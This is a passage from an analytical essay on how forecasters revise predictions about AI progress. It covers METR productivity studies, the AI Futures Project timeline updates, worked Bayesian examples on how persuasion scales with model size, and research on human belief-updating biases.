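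METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which is the kind of task that would show a large saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. METR now thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but says the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

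Surveys avoid that problem but rely on self-reports, which the first trial showed can be wrong. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimate of the gain in the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR prefers to measure value because people may use AI to do quick extra tasks that matter little. The median respondent's retrospective estimate for March 2025 was a 1.3-times gain in value, although METR was measuring a slowdown in that period. Both findings can be right, since they cover different people doing different work, but the discrepancy is a reason to discount the self-reports.

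METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR slightly favors the explanation that they answered more accurately because they knew how wrong the programmers had been. They might also have overreacted to that result, or AI might help less with their work.

### Do forecasters underrate benchmarks and overrate practical help?

Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. There is reasonable evidence for the claim about impressiveness. Of the ten forecasts above that concern AI performance and have a known result, seven were too low, two were about right and one was too high. Four of the ten come from the tournament, five from the 2025 survey, and the other is the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast.

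The tendency may have weakened, since forecasts in the 2025 survey were off by much less than those in the tournament. But the survey's respondents forecast only a year ahead, and they followed AI more closely than most forecasters do.

The evidence that forecasters overestimate how much AI helps people in practice comes mainly from two trials, METR's and the Active Site study of laboratory novices. In both, the forecasts were much too high. Both trials used models from 2025 and tested unusual situations. In METR's trial, participants had knowledge of their work that the AI lacked, and in the Active Site study, beginners had to carry out physical procedures. Nobody has recorded forecasts for enough trials of ordinary office work to show whether forecasters overestimate the benefit there too.

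OpenAI's higher rating for biological risk can be reconciled with the Active Site result, although the two seem to contradict each other. Epoch takes the rating to mean that forecasters had underestimated how much AI can help non-experts create a threat, whereas forecasters of the Active Site trial had overestimated AI's help. The rating was OpenAI's judgement about its models, and Epoch points to GPT-5.2 as the model that seems to have met the standard. The Active Site trial measured what novices actually did with older models.

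Customers paid nearly twice as much for AI as forecasters expected, which is the main evidence against the pattern. Epoch reads this as a sign that AI may be becoming useful faster than even people with short timelines predict. But revenue is weaker evidence of usefulness than of demand, because customers buy based on the benefit they expect. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, believed AI tools were saving them time when the tools were slowing them down, so they would presumably have paid for them.

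### Revisions without a clear cause

The June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute compares answers over time about the size of AI's impact, although its title includes the phrase "Update Their AI Timelines". In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040, using a 10-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

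Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Because these averages compare the same people, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the increases. The averages also mask larger individual changes in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by that much.

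The report doesn't link the increase to any particular result, so we can't tell whether it was a response to data or came from a change of method. The report also gives median dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. These are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The report doesn't compare them with earlier answers, so they aren't evidence of a revision.

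Comparing those dates with an older survey would be risky, because small changes in a question can change the answer a lot. The panel's main definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote in the same report refers instead to the top human performance on most such work.

In surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that asking the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition, which is about as much as that revision. The median forecast for the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding milestone, was 2116.

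### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in enough detail to separate their causes. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave four main reasons for the changes.

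| Reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| METR measured Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New data |
| METR replaced its time-horizon measure with version 1.1 | New way of measuring |
| Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5 | Partly new data, partly new measurement and further analysis of old data |
| Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one | Changed requirement |

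A simplified calculation shows how much each change could matter. It starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and counts a year of work as 2,000 hours. Reaching three years of work takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. Kokotajlo's faster rate cuts that to 48 months, and then lowering the requirement cuts it to 42. In this order, the faster rate accounts for 18 of the 24 months saved. Lowering the requirement first would save about 9 months instead of 6. The project's own model is more complicated, so these figures don't reproduce its dates.

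Lifland's revision supports the same conclusion, because his median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's even though the update doesn't list a lower requirement for him.

Kokotajlo attributes even the changed requirement to how impressive he found Opus 4.6, so the model affected his forecast both through its measured horizon and through his impression of it. This makes sense if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon implied. Otherwise, part of the revision counts the same evidence twice.

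The update also cites evidence from outside METR's tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also continued to predict that AI research would be automated even sooner than the project predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave those predictions little weight because many other researchers expect automation later.

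In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Its methods changed more. The original model relied on METR's time horizons, and the update, *Uplift and Revenue*, added other ways to forecast coding automation. The forecasters said this made them somewhat more confident, so the revision narrowed their range more than it shifted their central estimate.

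A year of new results should reduce forecasters' uncertainty on average but could easily increase it, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. If progress looks slow, the likely dates move later and spread over more years, partly because growth in computing power and the research workforce is expected to slow later on.

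## What makes an update justified?

An update is justified if the forecaster's belief moves in the direction the result supports, by an amount that matches the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule gives that amount, but only after the forecaster has decided what the result measures, how large its error is, and how closely the study resembles the situation in question. Forecasters who start with the same prior about how much a tenfold increase in compute adds to persuasion can reach a posterior of 1.47, 0.87 or 0.41 points from the same experiments, depending on those decisions.

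### What to check before changing a forecast

To justify an update, a result has to bear on the hypothesis the forecaster wrote down. A study of persuasion and model size can support or weaken the claim that larger models persuade more. Applying it to the claim that chatbots will swing an election requires further assumptions about reach, repetition and rival campaigns. A forecaster who greatly changes their estimate for the election claim after reading such a study is mostly relying on those assumptions, and should write them down too.

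To justify an update, a result must also be more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. The podcast's hosts both expected diminishing returns, so finding them gave neither host a reason to move towards the other's view, however well the study measured them.

A result's error limits how well it can distinguish between rival hypotheses. In the conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the pooled estimate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 0.27. If the errors are normally distributed and chance is their only source, the estimate is about 32 million times as probable under the hypothesis that the true gain is 1.5 points as under the hypothesis that it is zero.

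A ratio of 32 million from a survey experiment is not credible, because an estimate can mislead for reasons other than chance. The figure is based on the assumption that the gain in the study would carry over exactly to the setting of interest, but forecasters usually care about other people, formats and models. They therefore have to allow for transfer error, the gap between the gains in the two settings. If that gap has a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio drops to about 3.2.

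The same evidence should count only once. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reported the same experiments in *Science* as in its earlier preprint. A forecaster who updated on the preprint gets no new data from the journal version unless the numbers have changed. The paper's pooled estimate already includes the conversations behind its separate estimates for open and developer-trained models, so updating on all three counts those conversations twice. News articles about the study and the opinions of people who have read it also repeat its evidence.

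### One update on the gain from compute

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much a tenfold increase in compute will add to the average persuasive effect of the next frontier chatbots, which will have their developers' own post-training. Before reading the study, the forecaster expects a gain of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.75 (both numbers are invented). The forecaster therefore thinks scale probably helps a little, gives about a 25% chance that it doesn't help at all, and would be surprised by a gain above 2 points.

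When the prior and the errors are normally distributed, the formula for the update is short. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, write it as

posterior mean = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

where k is the weight on the new evidence. At k = 0 the forecaster ignores the study, and at k = 1 the forecaster adopts its estimate. The weight depends on three variances, which are squared standard deviations:

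k = prior variance / (prior variance + sampling variance + transfer variance)

The sampling variance is the square of the standard error. The transfer variance allows for real differences between the study and the setting of interest.

For the pooled estimate with no transfer error, the prior variance is 0.75² = 0.5625 and the sampling variance is 0.27² = 0.0729. This gives k = 0.5625 / 0.6354, or about 0.89. The estimate is 1.09 points above the prior mean, so the forecaster raises the forecast by about 0.97 points, to 1.47.

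| Estimate used | Standard error | Transfer error (standard deviation) | k | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1.59 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 0.25 |
| All models, 1.59 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Developer-trained models, 0.32 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The first two rows use the same data. Allowing for transfer error cuts the weight on the study from 0.89 to 0.34, so the forecaster moves about a third of the way to the estimate instead of most of the way. The posterior is also much wider.

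The third row differs from the first mainly because its estimate is lower. If the developer-trained estimate had been as precise as the pooled one, the posterior mean would have been 0.34 instead of 0.41, and both are far below 1.47. The estimate is close to what the forecaster expected, so its weight has little effect on the posterior mean.

For this forecaster's question, 1.47 is hard to defend, because it is right only if a slope pooled over open and commercial models applies without error to the next commercial ones. The developer-trained estimate comes from the right kind of model, but it mixes the effect of scale with differences in post-training, so it needs an allowance for transfer error too. With the same transfer error of 1 point, it gives 0.45. A posterior between about 0.4 and 0.9 seems reasonable. If the question were about open models with identical post-training, their own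 estimate of 1.83 would apply, giving a posterior of about 1.73.

A forecaster should choose which estimate to use, and what transfer error to assume, before seeing the results. One estimate raises the forecast and the other lowers it, so anyone who chooses afterwards can justify moving the forecast in whichever direction they prefer.

More participants would hardly change the second row. Even with no sampling error, a transfer error of 1 point would keep the posterior at 0.89. To learn much more, the forecaster would need a study closer to the setting of interest, such as one that applied the same post-training to two frontier models of different sizes.

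The formula also shows that counting evidence twice makes a forecaster overconfident. Suppose the forecaster in the first row treats the journal version as a second, independent study. The mean rises only from 1.47 to 1.52, but the standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.19. The forecaster will then give too little weight to a later study that disagrees.

A forecaster can make a similar error with a real replication. Suppose a new experiment uses the same format, similar participants and the same mix of models, and again finds 1.59. Its sampling error is independent of the first study's, but it shares the first study's transfer error, since both are equally far from the setting of interest. The second row's posterior should rise only from 0.87 to 0.88. A forecaster who treated the two transfer errors as independent would raise it to 1.06.

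### Why the expected posterior must equal the prior

As in the earlier table of conditional forecasts, a forecaster's possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the result that would lead to it, must average out to the prior:

P(H) = the sum, over all possible results r, of P(r) × P(H | r)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(r) × P(H | r) is the probability that the result is r and H is true. Exactly one result will occur, so adding these probabilities over every result gives the probability of H.

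The same rule holds in the worked example. Before the study, the forecaster's best guess of its estimate is the prior mean of 0.5, so the expected value of (estimate − prior mean) is zero, and the expected update is zero for any k. But the forecaster can predict roughly how far the posterior mean will move. With no transfer error, it will typically move about 0.7 points up or down. With a transfer error of 1 point, it will typically move about 0.44. These figures measure how much the forecaster expects to learn, which helps in deciding whether a study is worth waiting for or paying for.

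Forecasters should therefore make any update they can foresee now. If a forecaster gives a hypothesis a 60% probability but expects next month's studies to lower it to about 50% on average, the probability should be about 50% today. The same applies to a known bias. Of the ten forecasts of AI performance discussed earlier that have known results, seven were too low. A forecaster who concludes from this that the next result will also beat their estimate should raise the estimate now.

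The rule constrains only the average change, so a change in one direction can still be more likely than a change in the other. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in a hypothesis, and an upcoming test has a 90% chance of raising that to 95% and a 10% chance of cutting it to 45%. The average is still 90%, though confidence will probably go up. The same applies to forecasts with a deadline. If someone gives a 21% chance that a chatbot will exceed a certain persuasive effect by the end of 2028, that figure should drift down each month that passes without such a chatbot, and jump to 100% if one appears. A long run of small revisions in one direction therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster has been updating badly, though a long run of large ones is suspicious.

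The average is weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, so a forecaster can follow the rule and still expect another person's view to shift. Suppose one forecaster gives a hypothesis 60% and another gives it 1%, and a test has an 80% chance of being positive if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Each expects their own belief to stay the same on average. But each also thinks the evidence will probably favour their own side, and the first expects the second's 1% to rise to about 2.3%, while the second expects the first's 60% to fall to about 39%.

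People seem to grasp much of this intuitively. In an experiment in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2026), participants predicted how another person's belief in a factual statement would change after a signal that the participants did not see. When the two started with the same belief, participants expected no change on average, regardless of how accurate the source of the signal was. When their beliefs differed, participants expected the other person to move towards them, as the theory predicts. But they expected only slightly more movement from an accurate source than from an inaccurate one, although accuracy should have made a large difference. The paper attributes this mainly to participants' predictions about how the other person would respond to a given signal.

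### How far should a plateau move a belief about catastrophe?

A plateau in single-message persuasion should probably change a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophic persuasion only a little. The hosts of Justified Posteriors gave a loosely worded claim about super-persuasive AI probabilities of 60% and less than 1%. Suppose two people hold 60% and 1% as their probabilities that AI persuasion will one day cause a catastrophe, and a study then finds a clear plateau, with messages becoming no more persuasive as models grow beyond some size.

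With a likelihood ratio of 0.8, for example, the plateau is 80% as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the first person's prior odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, by 0.8 gives 1.2, a probability of about 55%. The second person's odds of 1 to 99 become 0.8 to 99, a probability of about 0.8%. The first person's probability falls by more than 5 percentage points and the second's by 0.2, although both have responded to the evidence equally strongly.

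There is a good case for a ratio closer to 1. The most dangerous forms of persuasion might involve months of conversation with a trusted assistant, millions of simultaneous conversations, or pressure on a few people with unusual power, and probably don't consist of a stranger reading 200 words. Single messages have already been a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots are in conversation. A plateau could occur just because 200 words leave little room for a better argument. An average over ordinary participants also can't show whether a few people are extremely easy to persuade.

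The case for a stronger update starts from the worry that persuasive skill will keep growing with general ability until it far exceeds anything humans can do. If so, some of that growth should appear even in short messages. We would expect a plateau if persuasion is limited by the audience, who have heard most of the arguments and have reasons for what they believe. That limit would apply in conversation too, and the small, uncertain gain from scale among developer-trained models is weak evidence for such a limit.

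The disagreement is largely about how much of the danger depends on rhetorical skill that grows with scale. Suppose the probability of a plateau is 60% if there will be no catastrophe or if a catastrophe will come by some other route, such as long relationships or a large number of conversations, but only 20% if a catastrophe will come through growing rhetorical skill. The likelihood ratio then depends on what share of the risk comes from rhetorical skill.

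| Share of the risk that depends on rhetorical skill growing with scale | Likelihood ratio of a plateau | 60% becomes | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.97 | 59% | 0.97% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 38% | 0.4% |

In the last row, the first person ends up with a probability of catastrophe below 50%, but the two people's estimates still differ greatly. They could learn more about their disagreement by comparing their answers in the first column.

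The expected-posterior rule also requires anyone who would find a plateau reassuring to find continued growth worrying. With the numbers in the middle row, a clear finding of no plateau has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which would raise a probability of 60% to about 66% and a probability of 1% to 1.3%. The single-message study actually found neither a clear plateau nor clear continued growth, so it justified almost no update.

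Repeating the single-message experiment wouldn't justify multiplying by 0.8 each time. Further studies would make it more certain that short messages have a plateau, but wouldn't show whether short messages matter for the catastrophe. In this example, even complete certainty about the plateau wouldn't lower the ratio below the figure in the table.

### How people actually update

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018), a review of several decades of experiments, concludes that people usually change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. Most of these experiments use urns or bags, so the experimenter knows the correct answer. In a standard example, 70% of the chips in one urn are red, compared with 30% in the other. Someone picks an urn at random, draws 12 chips, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people say there is about a 70% or 80% chance that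 the chips came from the mostly red urn. The correct answer is 97%.

Benjamin describes such errors by adding two exponents to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

When a person updates correctly, c and d both equal 1. If c is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, and a d below 1 means the same for the prior. Across the experiments in which both possibilities started out equally likely, c averaged 0.20, and it averaged 0.38 where participants earned money for accuracy. The likelihood ratio in the urn example is about 30, so these values would give answers of about 66% and 78%.

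The error gets worse as samples grow. Kahneman and Tversky gave people two decks of cards, one with a certain symbol on two-thirds of its cards and the other with that symbol on one-third. They then described samples from an unknown deck, and two-thirds of the cards in each sample had the symbol.

| Cards drawn | Cards with the symbol | Median answer | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 68% | 80% |
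| 12 | 8 | 70% | 94% |
| 60 | 40 | 70% | 99.9999% |

The median answer hardly changed, even though the largest sample was overwhelming evidence. People apparently judged by the proportion and ignored the number of cards. In later experiments, sample size had some influence, but less than it should have.

Forecasters can also move too far. In Benjamin's summary, people tend to do so when the two hypotheses make similar predictions, so that the evidence is weak, and when the evidence agrees with what they already believe. They may also move too far when the prior is extreme and the evidence points the other way, because they give the prior too little weight. If d were 0.5, for instance, someone who started at odds of 1 to 99 would treat them as about 1 to 10 before considering the evidence.

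The plateau example has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it resembles cases where people overreact. The Active Site trial looks more like cases where they underreact, since the forecasters seemed to revise by less than their conditional forecasts implied. But a small response to strong data can also be sensible. Participants in an urn experiment know exactly how the chips relate to the question, while a forecaster may be discounting a large study because its results may not transfer to the question. Readers can distinguish such a discount from underreaction only if the forecaster writes it down.

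Benjamin warns against assuming that errors measured in the laboratory are equally large in ordinary life. In one experiment, accounting students underreacted less when the problem was about accounting than when it was abstract. But in an experimental market, people neglected prior probabilities more when the task involved stocks than when it involved balls and urns.

Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people who use research in their work: policymakers, development staff and researchers, mostly at events or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. In the main test, participants said how much they expected a programme to raise school enrolment, saw hypothetical results from two studies, and then gave their expectations again. The experimenters randomly varied whether one result was 2 points above or below the participant's expectation, and the width of the confidence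 intervals.

Participants gave more weight to good news. The odds that they moved more than halfway to the new evidence were about twice as high when the result was better than expected. They also took too little account of the width of the confidence intervals, though this finding was noisier and statistically significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville then simulated how the typical participant would respond to six realistic studies. The simulated participant expected an effect of 4.5 points, with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide. Correct updating gives an effect of 4.1 points and an interval 3.2 points wide.

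In the compute example, a forecaster who neglects precision would give the two estimates similar weights. Without transfer error, the correct weights are 0.89 for the pooled estimate and 0.49 for the developer-trained one. With a weight of 0.69 for both, the forecaster would move too little on the pooled estimate, to 1.25, and slightly too much on the developer-trained one. The mistake would cause a larger error if the imprecise developer-trained estimate had also been surprising.

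The bias towards good news is less certain. Benjamin found that almost all psychology experiments support it, but that results in economics are mixed. *Belief updating*, a discussion paper from the WZB research centre in Berlin, found no sign of it when only money was at stake. It could still affect forecasts about AI, since people who fear persuasive chatbots may welcome a plateau, while people who sell them may not.

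Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between policymakers, development staff and researchers. Their priors did differ, with policymakers expecting larger effects and being more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. How results were presented seemed to matter more than profession, because people responded more appropriately to precision when they saw the sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

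### Are exact priors false precision?

A sceptic can object that nobody has good grounds for a prior of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 0.75. A different invented prior would have given a different posterior, so reporting 0.87 to two decimal places makes the estimate look more rigorous than it is.

The objection is partly right. The table repeats the update on the pooled estimate with other priors to show how much the invented numbers matter.

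| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Posterior without transfer error | Posterior with a transfer error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.47 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

If the study transferred perfectly, the choice of prior mean would hardly matter, because the data would largely determine the posterior. With a realistic allowance for imperfect transfer, the posterior ranges from about 0.5 to 1.2, and the forecaster should report that range instead of 0.87. Someone who avoids numbers still makes these choices when deciding whether a study is "fairly convincing", but other people can't see or vary them.

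A prior can also be rough and still be usable. Vivalt and Coville asked participants to put weights on 15 ranges of possible effects, not to give a standard deviation. Most participants used five ranges or fewer, which was enough to calculate how far each person should have moved. A forecaster could do the same here by giving, say, a 25% chance to a gain below zero, 50% to a gain between 0 and 1 point, and 25% to anything higher.

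As Benjamin describes, the probabilities people assign to ranges depend on how the question divides up the possibilities, so splitting one range into two can raise the total they assign to it. Asking the question twice, with different ranges, would show how much the probabilities change.

The objection is strongest for the probability of catastrophe. Past forecasts of persuasion gains or benchmark scores show roughly how large the errors usually are, but there is no such record for catastrophes caused by persuasion. A person who says 60% might have said 50% on another day, and that difference is larger than the update from a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which moves 60% to about 55%. Here it is more honest to report the likelihood ratio and the reasons for it than to report the new probability. Readers can then apply the ratio to their own priors.
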